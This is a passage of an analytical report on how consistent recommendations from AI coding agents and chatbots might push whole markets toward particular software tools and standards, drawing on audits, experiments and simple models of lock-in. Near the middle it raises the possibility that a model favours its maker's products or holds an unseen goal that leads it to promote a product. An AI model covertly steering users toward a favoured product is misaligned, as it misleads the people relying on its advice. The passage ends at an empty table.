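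Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, had one group play the game and leave written advice for the next. In one version, each new player privately read the advice of one earlier player. In another, every player received a sheet with all the advice. In the third, the experimenters also read the advice aloud, so that everyone knew everyone else had heard it. Groups came closest to the best outcome in this third version.

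The difference between the second and third versions matters most, because players had access to the same advice in both. When the advice was read aloud, players no longer had to worry that someone hadn't looked at the sheet. This supports the theory that a public recommendation works by changing what people expect of each other.

The experiment used small groups of people whose advisers had just played the same game, so it can't show how much people would trust a machine's advice. Public advice can also fail when earlier players tell everyone to play safe, because hearing this read aloud gives the next group another reason to play safe.

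### Conventions among language models

If AI systems increasingly act on people's behalf, they may also form conventions with each other. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In every round, two agents each picked a name from the same list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. An agent could see only its own recent rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The groups still settled on shared names.

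They also settled on some names more often than chance would explain, even where a single agent with no history showed no preference. The formula from van de Rijt's restricted-choice condition can help explain this. Suppose an agent with no history picks A or B with equal probability. Once it has a history, it looks at two earlier choices and copies them if they agree, but picks A 60 per cent of the time if they differ. Testing single agents with no history would reveal no bias. But in a large group that starts with an even split and where everyone chooses again each round, A's share would rise to 55 per cent after one round, 60 per cent after two and over 90 per cent after eleven.

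A developer who checks for favouritism by asking a model the same question thousands of times would miss a bias like this, because it appears only when the model reacts to others' choices. Testing whole groups would reveal it. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival name. A large enough minority of such agents could overturn an established convention, though the number required varied widely between models.

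The names had no merits of their own, so the experiment can't show whether a group of models would keep a worse option when a better one was available. The models, which included several versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also much older than the ones people use now, and newer models may have different biases. The title of *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) indicates that mixed groups of people and bots can still herd, which means choosing an option mainly for its popularity rather than its expected benefit. But a bot that copies a popular choice has a different role from an adviser that many people consult.

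None of these experiments gave many people the same AI system's advice about a choice with increasing returns. Researchers could do this by adapting the song website so that people gain more from an option when more others in their world choose it. In half of the worlds, one AI system would recommend the same option to everyone who consulted it. In the other half, each person would consult a separate adviser that recommended a randomly chosen option.

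Such an experiment would need many worlds as well as many people. In Arthur's model, an advice share of 2 per cent raises an option's chance of winning from 50 to 88 per cent when the barriers are at ±50. Researchers would need about 22 worlds with common advice and 22 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Each contest lasts around 1,900 adoptions with the advice and 2,500 without it, so the experiment would require nearly 100,000 participants. A market that tips sooner would need far fewer people per world, but it would give the advice less time to have an effect.

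## What AI systems recommend, and how consistently

AI advice can act as common advice only if it is consistent, and this is easiest to check in software. The tools a program uses are visible in its code, so a researcher can request the same program a hundred times without mentioning any tool and count how often each one appears. Software tools also tend to have increasing returns, since widely used tools have more tutorials, bug fixes and people who know them.

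### Programming languages and libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder and DeepSeek LLM. The models used Python for 90 to 97 per cent of ordinary programming tasks that named no language.

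The researchers then described five projects for which Python is a poor choice because the program has to be fast, and collected 100 answers per project from each model. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Seven of the eight models usually chose it for a trading platform that had to react almost instantly. None ever chose Rust, a language designed for fast programs that handle memory safely.

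A model can make the same choice every time while other models choose differently. For a web server that handles many requests at once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used JavaScript in all 100 answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku used Python in all 100, and Llama used Go in all 100. If equal numbers of developers consulted each of these models, the advice would give no language an overall lead.

The models differed less in their choice of libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Across 525 Python tasks, all eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often. For a simple web server, 88 per cent of answers used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9 per cent used FastAPI, a newer library whose popularity was growing faster. The models never used Polars, a newer alternative to pandas. Twist and colleagues got similar results when they varied how strictly the prompt asked for an outside library, so the pattern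 did not depend on one wording.

### Cloud companies and other providers

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) looked at which companies' services appear in AI-generated code. They tested seven models on 30 kinds of application and asked each model to write each program 20 times. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen-Plus. For speech recognition, Google's service appeared in more than 78 per cent of all the programs and in 98.6 per cent of those written by DeepSeek-V2.5.

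They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one provider gets everything. The median was 0.80. With ten providers, this could mean that one gets 90 per cent of the recommendations and the other nine share the rest. But the index is also 0.80 if two providers get half each, in which case neither gains a lead over the other. A high Gini index therefore shows that most providers get few or no recommendations, but not that a single provider is ahead.

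The advice also differed from the market. Amazon had 32 per cent of the cloud market and Microsoft 23 per cent, but when the models wrote code for cloud hosting, more than 30 per cent of programs used Amazon and only 2 per cent used Microsoft. On these figures, the advice hardly helps the market leader and mostly hurts the company in second place. The comparison is rough because the prompts asked for "open-source services", while market shares reflect what companies spend, including large firms that would never choose a provider this way.

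Zhang and colleagues also found that models replaced a service already in the user's code in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or 2 per cent. Models therefore influence the choice of provider mostly when someone starts a project, which is also when switching costs are lowest.

Asking the models for several versions that used different services made their choices less concentrated, but asking them to be fair and objective did not. A developer can therefore weaken the models' push toward particular services, but has to think of asking for alternatives.

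### Agents that choose for the user

Newer coding agents install tools and write the code that depends on them, so the user may never see a list of options. The most detailed audits of agents' choices come from Amplifying, which also sells private benchmarks to toolmakers and so benefits if toolmakers worry about those choices.

For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 requests such as "i need a database, what should i use". The requests covered 20 categories of tool and four sample projects, with five wordings per category and three runs of each prompt. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. In some categories, the agent nearly always chose the same tool. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, got 152 of 162 picks in its category, and the payment company Stripe got 64 of 70.

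Recommendations varied much more in other categories. With the same model, prompt and project, all three runs produced the same tool 73 per cent of the time. That figure was 93 per cent for package managers but 40 per cent for tools that send live updates. Rewording the request changed the most common choice about a quarter of the time. Random variation weakens a persistent nudge without removing it. If a model recommends A in 70 per cent of answers and B in 30 per cent, every 100 people who follow its advice add 40 to A's lead, compared with 100 if it always recommended A.

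The advice was therefore least consistent in some of the categories with no clear favourite, where a small push could matter most. Consistent advice sometimes favoured a newer tool over the established one. Zustand, a newer library for managing an app's data, got 65 per cent of picks, while its well-known rival Redux was never the main recommendation.

The choice also depended on the project. To put an app online, the agent always chose Vercel for JavaScript projects and usually chose Railway for Python ones. Tools therefore compete separately for each kind of project, and advice could still select a different standard for each.

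### When a new model changes the advice

Ong and Vikati report that the three Claude models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories, but this count leaves out several differences within projects. The models agreed in 38 of 54 cases, or 70 per cent, when each category is counted separately for each project.

The clearest reversal involved Prisma and Drizzle, two tools that connect JavaScript programs to databases. Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79 per cent of the time and Drizzle 21 per cent. Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle 60 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 chose it every time. Each percentage is based on at most 15 answers, so it is rough, but the shift towards Drizzle is clear. In Arthur's model with barriers at ±50 and an advice share of 2 per cent, Drizzle's chance of winning would be about 24 per cent if everyone consulted Sonnet 4.5, 60 per cent with Opus 4.5 and 88 per cent with Opus 4.6.

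A reversal like this weakens the push only if no standard has locked in by the time the new model is released. If Prisma had already locked in, the new model's advice might have come too late to change the outcome.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the February prompts with Claude Fable 5. The winner stayed the same in 13 of 19 comparable categories. Fable 5 now picked Stripe and GitHub Actions every time in their categories. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose training data end in the same month, had the same top pick on 80 per cent of 248 shared prompts.

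The newer models also wrote more features themselves instead of using an existing tool, with custom code rising from 11 per cent of choices for Sonnet 4.5 to 21 per cent for Fable 5. Custom code does not increase any tool's lead, but it may only postpone the choice of a tool. Fable included a note naming Redis as a possible replacement with all 16 of the caches (temporary stores for frequently used data) it wrote itself.

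### Do different companies' agents agree?

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.3 with Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its own company's coding agent. The models had the same top choice in seven of 12 categories. In six of those the choice was custom code, and in the seventh it was Grafana, a product used to search and display a program's logs.

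*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, July 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 5 with two Chinese models in their makers' agents. It draws on 1,860 answers to 60 questions, asked in both English and Chinese across five projects. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) summarises a larger study by Armature, which covered 5,292 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Armature sells services that help toolmakers get coding agents to choose their products.

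| Comparison | How often the top choice was the same |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, two runs | 79% |
| Kimi K3, two runs | 70% |
| GLM-5.2, two runs | 65% |
| Any two of these models, in English | 59–63% |
| Any two of these models, in Chinese | 45–52% |
| All three of these models, in English | 47% |
| Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, all three | 42% |

The agreement figures for three systems look low partly because three answers can differ in more ways than two. Answers also vary randomly, so even two models with identical preferences would agree only about as often as each agrees with itself. This makes 60 per cent closer to the maximum than it looks.

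These rates suggest that AI advice pushes people substantially, but not uniformly, toward the same option. If each answer favours A over B three times out of four, two answers agree about 63 per cent of the time. Every hundred people who follow the advice would then add about 50 to A's lead (75 choosing A minus 25 choosing B), half of what unanimous advice would add.

Language can change the recommendation even when the task stays the same. Companies that mainly serve China got less than 2 per cent of each model's picks when the questions were in English, and 20 to 31 per cent when they were in Chinese. Much of this difference is sensible, since some Western services don't work well in China, but it may also push English and Chinese speakers towards different standards. Language made no difference on two specialised questions, where all three models chose the database TiDB in all 48 answers.

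### Business strategy and personal finance

Business decisions are harder to score than code, so researchers often force a choice between two options. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested seven systems this way, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, running each 50 times on each of seven common dilemmas. Most systems advised companies to make distinctive products instead of competing on cost, to help workers with technology instead of replacing them, and to favour the long term. The systems differed substantially only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones.

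The researchers then tested ChatGPT-5 with more than 15,000 variations in prompting. The share of favoured answers changed by less than 2 per cent for product strategy and the use of technology, and by about 22 per cent on average for the other five dilemmas, mostly because of the order in which the prompt listed the options. This order effect weakens the overall push towards the favoured answers if users list options in random order, but biases everyone's answers in the same direction if they all copy one template. In a further 15,000 trials, details about the company changed the answers by only 11 per cent on average.

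This is good evidence that AI systems share a preference, but that preference might not be one that could create a lasting standard. If most companies try to make distinctive products, competing on cost may become more profitable for the rest, which is the opposite of increasing returns. One of the dilemmas, whether to centralise authority, does concern institutional design, but a company can usually decentralise without waiting for others to do the same, so this is a much weaker test than a choice of contract clause or legal system.

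A model's recommendations can also depend on the user's role. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), telling a model that it reported to the chief executive significantly changed its investment choices in five of eight models. Advice that varies with the user's position is less likely to push everyone the same way, unless most users hold the same position. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that different models gave households broadly similar advice, but that the same prompt could produce different recommendations when repeated.

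### Similar compared with what?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and reported that different models often gave very similar answers. When 25 of them each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models on 12 topics and found more than two clusters in every topic. It also criticized the earlier paper for comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about cooking, even if they express different ideas.

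The audits of coding tools also need a human baseline, but Amplifying's audits did not put the same questions to human developers. If 80 per cent of developers would choose Stripe without AI, two developers picked at random would agree at least 64 per cent of the time. AI systems that agreed at the same rate would not be making choices more uniform.

The number of choices the advice changes also depends on what developers would have chosen without it. Suppose 100 developers each get a recommendation, 91 are told to use Stripe, and all 100 follow the advice. If 80 of the 100 would have chosen Stripe anyway, the advice gives Stripe 11 extra users.

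### Why models share preferences

Developers train most models on overlapping collections of web text, using similar methods. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI and human legal judgments, lists this overlap among the likely reasons that models give similar answers. If most example programs in the training text use Flask, many models will learn to use it too.

The way a model chooses its words can then exaggerate a small difference. Temperature controls how random this choice is. Suppose a model has learned probabilities of 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, and the recommendation depends on a single word. At temperature T, the odds of A become (60/40)^(1/T), so the model recommends A 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 66 per cent at 0.6 and 88 per cent at 0.2. Twist and colleagues found that models with lower default temperatures tended to use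 fewer libraries.

But how often a tool appears in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Python didn't have the most contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub until 2024, so Twist and colleagues suspect that AI developers trained their models on extra Python or encouraged its use in later training. Agents also don't always choose tools they know. In Armature's study, they mentioned PayPal in 139 sessions and never chose it.

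Later training often rewards answers that people prefer, which could turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to recommend A or B, and raters prefer A 55 per cent of the time. In the standard mathematical account, the odds that the trained model recommends A are (55/45)^(1/β), where a small β lets training move the model further from its starting behaviour. With β at 0.1, the model recommends A about 88 per cent of the time. Preference training could create a shared lean in this way, but the audits above did not test whether it did.

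The developer's standing instructions are another possible cause. Ong argues that the published instructions for Claude Code and Codex are neutral about tools, and that training data, the project and outside companies' influence matter more. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a future study, cites evidence that Claude Code's preferred libraries change when Anthropic releases a new model, not when it changes only the surrounding software. But instructions may still matter for particular products. When asked which AI model an app should use, Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 answers of the July audit, and Ong and Vikati could not see its instructions. In English, the two Chinese agents never recommended their own makers.

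Commercial interests are harder to identify. Claude chose Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, in 63 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent for OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent chose Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27 per cent of answers in its category, and Claude never did. The training data for that Claude model ended in August 2025, so it can't have learned about the Bun purchase from those data. Later training or standing instructions could still have made it favour Bun. More recently, Amplifying (2026) reported that OpenAI's Dots agent builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default.

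If each company's model favours that company's products, these biases partly cancel across the market. Shared training data is more likely to bias the market as a whole, because it can shift every model's advice in the same direction. Web search could do this too. Codex searched the web in 94 per cent of Armature's sessions, and agents repeatedly rejected the email service Mailgun after reading about a limit on its free plan. A company might therefore change the advice of several agents at once by rewriting one page.

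A model might also have a goal, intended by its developer or not, that leads it to promote a product. Counting how often it recommends the product can't reveal such a goal. Researchers could test for favouritism by describing the same product repeatedly and changing only the stated owner. If the recommendation changed with the owner, that would be evidence of favouritism, but it wouldn't show why the model had it.

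### Telling merit from habit

A strong preference for the better option is not a bias. GitHub Actions is a sensible choice for a project already on GitHub, and recommending a Chinese text-message service for users in China may simply reflect what works there. Such advice mostly helps people find an option they would have preferred anyway.

Python's popularity with the models is harder to defend for programs that need to run fast. When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for the same five projects, the top-ranked language matched the one they used most in only seven of 40 cases. The models rarely ranked Python highly, yet wrote most of the projects in it. Asking a model which language to use may therefore lead to a different choice than asking it to write the program.

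The evidence about libraries is less clear. Models used NumPy in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not, but a program can differ from the reference and still be good. To measure merit directly, researchers could build the same programs with each tool and compare their speed, running costs and security flaws. They could then swap the tools' names in those results and ask a model to choose between them. A model that relied on familiarity rather than merit would still choose the more familiar name, even when it was attached to the worse results.

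Increasing returns complicate this test because popularity is itself a benefit. Flask may be the right choice for one developer because so many others know it, even if FastAPI would be better for everyone were it equally popular. Researchers could separate the effects of popularity and performance by inventing tools with no history and randomly varying the stated performance and number of users of each. They could then estimate the adviser's adoption function, which is how its recommendations change as the number of users rises, and so how strongly its advice would reinforce an early lead.

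## Whether AI advice changes adoption and whether the change lasts

A consistent recommendation has no effect unless people act on it, and it selects a standard only if the result lasts after the advice stops. Software again offers the best evidence, because public code shows which tools people and AI agents ended up using.

### How often people act on the advice

On GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers then merge (accept) or reject. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 per cent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. The figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), and count only the agents that GitHub could detect, so the true share is probably higher.

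Most changes that AI agents make to existing projects involve no choice of tool, because someone chose the project's tools long ago. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents in 1,832 fairly popular projects. Only 345 of them, or 1.3 per cent, added a new dependency, meaning an outside package that the project had not used before. Maintainers merged 198 of the 345, so 0.7 per cent of all the pull requests gave a project a new package.

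The additions were also varied. The 345 pull requests made 2,128 additions of 1,119 different packages, and the most commonly added Python package appeared in only 24 of 200 pull requests. When Twist and colleagues asked models for a simple web server, the models usually chose Flask over the newer FastAPI. In the real projects, FastAPI was among the ten Python libraries agents imported most often, and Flask was not. One busy project can contribute many pull requests, so the ranking is rough. But an agent that joins an existing project probably uses the libraries already there, whatever it would have recommended to a beginner.

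The advice therefore has its best chance when a project or programmer is new, which is also when people use AI most. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that coding agents were more common in younger projects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million contributions to GitHub. In the United States in 2024, AI wrote about 41 per cent of the functions from people who had just joined the site and 28 per cent from its most experienced users.

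### Which choices did the advice change?

A merged pull request shows that a maintainer accepted the agent's choice, but the maintainer might have made the same choice without the agent. Acceptance can also be partial. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that developers often revise agents' code substantially before merging it.

If an adviser always recommends A, the advice share follows from two numbers, A's share of choices with the advice (s) and without it (b). The followers all choose A and everyone else chooses it at the old rate, so s = φ + (1 − φ)b, and

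φ = (s − b)/(1 − b)

Suppose 65 per cent of developers choose A when they have the assistant. The advice share is 30 per cent if 50 per cent would have chosen A anyway, 12.5 per cent if 60 per cent would have, and zero if 65 per cent would have.

Twist and Zhang measured only the agents' choices, so b cannot be estimated from their figures. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared agents with people across 117,062 changes to projects' dependencies, but they were studying security. One of their findings was that 2.46 per cent of the versions agents selected had flaws that were already public. Comparing projects with and without agents would not be enough to estimate b either, because people who use agents may have different tastes. A company that makes a coding assistant could estimate b by showing a random half of users a neutral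 list of options instead of a recommendation, then checking which tool each project was using a year later.

### Languages before and after AI assistants

In August 2025 TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most-used language on GitHub. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* reports that TypeScript had 2.63 million contributors, 66 per cent more than a year earlier, while Python had grown by 48 per cent and JavaScript by 25 per cent. TypeScript led Python by about 42,000 contributors, or less than 2 per cent.

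GitHub, which sells a coding assistant, attributes much of this to AI. It argues in *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* that people come to associate certain technologies with convenience and then choose them again. TypeScript is JavaScript with labels for the type of each piece of data, which let a computer catch some of an assistant's mistakes before the program runs.

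There are good reasons to doubt that AI advice was the main cause of TypeScript's rise. Linuxiac points out that popular frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript by default, so a developer may use it without asking for advice. The growth figures also imply that all three languages had between about 1.6 and 1.8 million contributors a year earlier, so a modest difference in growth was enough to change their order. And the models that Twist and colleagues tested overwhelmingly wrote Python when nobody named a language, so Python should have pulled ahead if developers had simply followed the models' default.

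The argument about type labels also has mixed support. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) estimated that 25 to 45 per cent of files contained AI-written code, depending on the language. The share was highest in languages with strict types, but Java, which also has strict types, had the lowest share.

Other rankings have hardly moved. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm that ranks languages by GitHub activity and questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, expected AI tools to change which languages people use but could not yet see this change in data published in April. In its ranking, Rust was 20th, although assistants should have made this difficult language easier to use. The TIOBE index, which counts courses and skilled engineers, among other things, had a largely stable top ten in October, according to Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not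 Go)* (2026). *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026) reports that Go replaced Rust in the top ten a month later, which suggests that small monthly movements mean little.

These rankings would be slow to show a real effect. RedMonk's ranking accumulates activity over many years, so if a language with 10 per cent of ten years' activity attracts 15 per cent in the eleventh, its share of the total rises only to about 10.5 per cent. The data have also become worse while agents have spread. Fewer people post questions on Stack Overflow, and RedMonk found an unexplained fall in the GitHub pull requests it could count. According to guenhter's *GitHub Language Trends*, GitHub removed language labels from its public record of activity in October 2025, so comparisons across that date have to combine two different measures.

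### Do new tools now spread more slowly?

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) proposes that AI assistants make popular programming tools more popular, because models have seen more examples of those tools and so help people more with them. All About Industries' *These Are the Most Important Programming Languages in 2025* reports a similar prediction from IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Its analysts thought AI might narrow programming to a handful of general-purpose languages, and gave the apparent decline of R, a language for statistics, as an early sign. A year later, R was rising in the TIOBE index and Julia, another specialised language, had returned to its top 20. The index is too noisy to settle whether the prediction is right, but R's apparent decline has not continued there.

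Daniotti and colleagues found that American programmers experimented more when they used more AI. Comparing each programmer with themselves at other times, they estimated that having AI write 30 per cent of one's functions goes with using 2.2 per cent more new libraries and 3.5 per cent more new combinations of libraries. They caution that the study was not designed to establish causes. For example, starting an unfamiliar project may lead someone to use both more AI and more new libraries.

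Each programmer can try more tools even as programmers' choices become more alike. If an assistant introduces a hundred programmers to pandas, each has tried something new, but pandas has gained a hundred users. Daniotti and colleagues partly address this concern, since they also found more combinations of tools that nobody had used before. But their data end in 2024, when a person still typed or approved most of the code.

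A sharper test would compare libraries released a few months before a model's training data end with similar ones released a few months after. If the later group gained users more slowly until the next model appeared, and then caught up, the likely reason would be that the first model's training data didn't cover them.

### How advice could feed the next model

A recommendation can outlast the model that made it if it changes what later models learn. For example, an assistant might recommend a library that some developers then use in their projects. They publish their code, report bugs and write guides. The next model is trained on this material, so it learns from more examples of the library, writes better code with it and recommends it more often.

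People who ignore AI recommendations can also strengthen the loop. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that teams choosing a technology consider how well AI writes code with it. This is sensible for each team, but it makes having more existing code an advantage in itself, which is another source of increasing returns.

The loop does not necessarily produce lock-in. Here is a simple new calculation. Let x be A's share of the relevant code in the training data, and suppose the model recommends A with odds of (x/(1 − x))^k. If k is 1, the model recommends A exactly as often as A appears. If k is 2, the model exaggerates, and recommends A 69 per cent of the time when A's share is 60 per cent. A fraction u of new projects follow the model, and the others choose A or B with equal probability. Near an even split, one extra percentage point in the training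 data adds k points to the recommendations and u × k points to new code. A lead can therefore sustain itself only if

u × k > 1

With k = 2 and 40 per cent uptake, a 60 per cent share for A in the old code leads to about 58 per cent in the new code, and A's lead slowly disappears. With 60 per cent uptake, A's share of the new code is about 62 per cent and eventually settles near 72 per cent. A model that only reproduces the shares in its training data can't sustain a lead unless everybody follows its advice.

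The threshold falls if the others also respond to popularity. If half of them copy a random earlier user and half toss a coin, an uptake of 33 per cent is enough at k = 2. In software, a small increase in visible popularity may have less effect than this. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) added signs of popularity to randomly chosen Python packages and found little or no effect on downloads. However, a few packages with more than 100,000 downloads each made the averages very uncertain, and extra working code is more useful to the next developer than such signs.

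People now often ask AI assistants questions they once asked in public, so new tools may also accumulate fewer public answers, which would give the next model less to learn from. Zig, a young language, ranked 58th in RedMonk's GitHub data but 83rd on Stack Overflow. RedMonk thinks Stack Overflow's decline is probably hurting young languages like Zig most in its rankings.

### The lock-in hypothesis

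The fullest study of such a loop, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), concerns beliefs rather than technology. It proposes that AI systems learn people's opinions, repeat them with authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced.

In a mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, and people combine that with their own measurements. Each person mistakenly treats the AI as an independent source, although its belief already includes theirs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report their increased confidence to the AI, and count it again.

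The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's stated confidence, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. When the AI states one unit of confidence, each of the N − 1 people counts it as λ₂ units. The AI then weights each of their reports by λ₁, so the original unit comes back as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this product is at most 1. If it is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value, because confidence in the early errors multiplies each round while new measurements only add to the evidence.

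With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and ten round trips shrink an echo to about an eighth of its size. Raising both weights to 0.11 increases the product to 1.21, and ten round trips then make the echo nearly seven times larger. When an AI has millions of users, even small weights can push the product above 1, but Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person usually falls as a group grows. If the AI gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), so that it roughly averages them, the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own, however many people there are.

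They also simulated the loop with 100 agents running on the language model GPT-4.1 nano. The agents' starting opinions came from an internet debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, they converged near one extreme. But the researchers set how far the agents trusted the authority, and the agents received no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can work under favourable conditions, but not that people would behave this way.

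WildChat records how 167,062 people used a ChatGPT mirror site over a year. An analysis of about 838,000 of its conversations measured the variety of concepts in users' messages and looked for a sudden bend in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of GPT. On the main measure, which covers moral, political and religious concepts, variety turned downwards at all three switches that could be tested. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the analysis followed the same heavy users over time, all six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

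Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. A new version might change what people ask because it is better at certain tasks, which would change the trend even if its developer had trained it on no new human data. People might also write about fewer topics without their opinions converging. The study makes the training loop plausible, but it is weak evidence that AI advice has locked in a belief, and it did not test the choice of a technology.

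### When the adviser can look things up

Live search weakens the loop because it lets an agent learn about tools created after its training. OpenAI's Codex used live search in nearly all of its sessions in Armature's study. Documentation that a developer supplies has a similar effect, and library makers can now write guides for agents as well as for people. Recommendations then depend less on old code, so k in the notation above falls.

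Many projects contain a configuration file with instructions for agents. If the file names the project's database and testing tool, the agent's preference matters much less. Twist and Zhang suggest that this kind of context helps explain why agents in real projects used 3,988 different outside libraries, while models answering isolated questions used few.

Neither search nor configuration files are a complete remedy. An agent that is confident in its answer may not search, and search engines tend to rank well-known tools highly. Configuration files can also spread a choice if people copy them from one project to the next, as lawyers copy contract clauses.

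### Cheap rewriting

AI could also loosen lock-in by making it easier to switch. Bun, the JavaScript program that Anthropic bought, had been written in Zig since 2021. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that porting about 535,000 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, so this account is not independent. Willison (2026), an outside programmer, quotes Sumner's statement that Anthropic's coding agent had been running on the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed", and found some confirmation in a personal copy of the agent, which contained signs of the new version.

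The port went unnoticed because people who used Bun kept their commands, files and habits, and no one else had to change anything. The agents could also check the old program to see exactly what the new one should do. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls a company's code the most faithful specification of its product, because it contains years of small decisions recorded nowhere else. Cheap rewrites work best when they copy those decisions, which also preserves the standard that users see.

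Cloudflare's work on Next.js, a popular website framework, is similar. For 18 months, Cloudflare's customers had relied on an awkward adapter to run Next.js on its computers. According to Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Cloudflare then had AI agents rebuild the framework, with no human typing the code. The rebuilt version makes it easier to change hosting companies, which weakens one kind of lock-in, but it also gives developers another reason to write websites for Next.js.

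The effort of converting is only part of what keeps an adopter from switching. Suppose a better option would gain each adopter 5 units, and AI reduces the effort of conversion from 10 units to 1. If leaving also means losing 2 units of help from other users, an adopter who would have stayed before (10 + 2 is more than 5) should now leave (1 + 2 is less than 5). If leaving means losing 8 units because nobody else can read the new format, the adopter should still stay (1 + 8 is more than 5).

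That second case describes a communication protocol, the set of rules two programs follow to exchange messages. An agent could rewrite a company's mail program in an afternoon, but the company's customers would still be using the old protocol. AI can help indirectly by adding support for both protocols, so that nobody has to switch first. Legal language is harder to convert. A program can replace a clause in a thousand contracts in seconds, but the other parties have to agree, and no court has yet ruled on the new wording. Habits are hard to change because people have to relearn them. Software has made it easy to rearrange a keyboard for decades, but most people still type on QWERTY.

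When migration is easy, advice can also influence more choices. Suppose a market has 10,000 existing projects and 500 new ones a year, and 5 per cent of the projects choosing a standard follow the advice. If only new projects choose, 25 a year follow it. If a fifth of the existing projects also reconsider each year, 125 do. An early lead would be easier to reverse, but a common adviser could also more easily move everyone to the standard it currently recommends.

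### A range for the advice share

No study has measured the advice share directly, but we can estimate a rough range by multiplying four quantities: the share of choices that involve AI, the share of the AI's choices that people accept, the share of those acceptances in which the person would have taken whichever option the AI picked, and the AI's net lean towards A.

For a software library, GitHub's 40 per cent stands in for AI's involvement, and the 57 per cent of dependency-adding pull requests that maintainers merged stands in for acceptance. The lean comes from the audits in which different models had the same top choice about 60 per cent of the time. With only two options and the same probability of favouring A in every answer, that rate of agreement would imply a split of about 72 to 28, or a net lean of nearly 45 per cent. The third quantity is unknown, so the table uses a range of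 assumed values.

There is less evidence for legal templates. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated how much text in several kinds of public document showed signs of AI assistance. The share in government press releases reached 13.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, but that figure is old and press releases are a different kind of writing from legal templates. The other figures for protocols and templates come from software or are assumptions.

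| | Software library | Communication protocol | Legal template |
|---|---|---|---|
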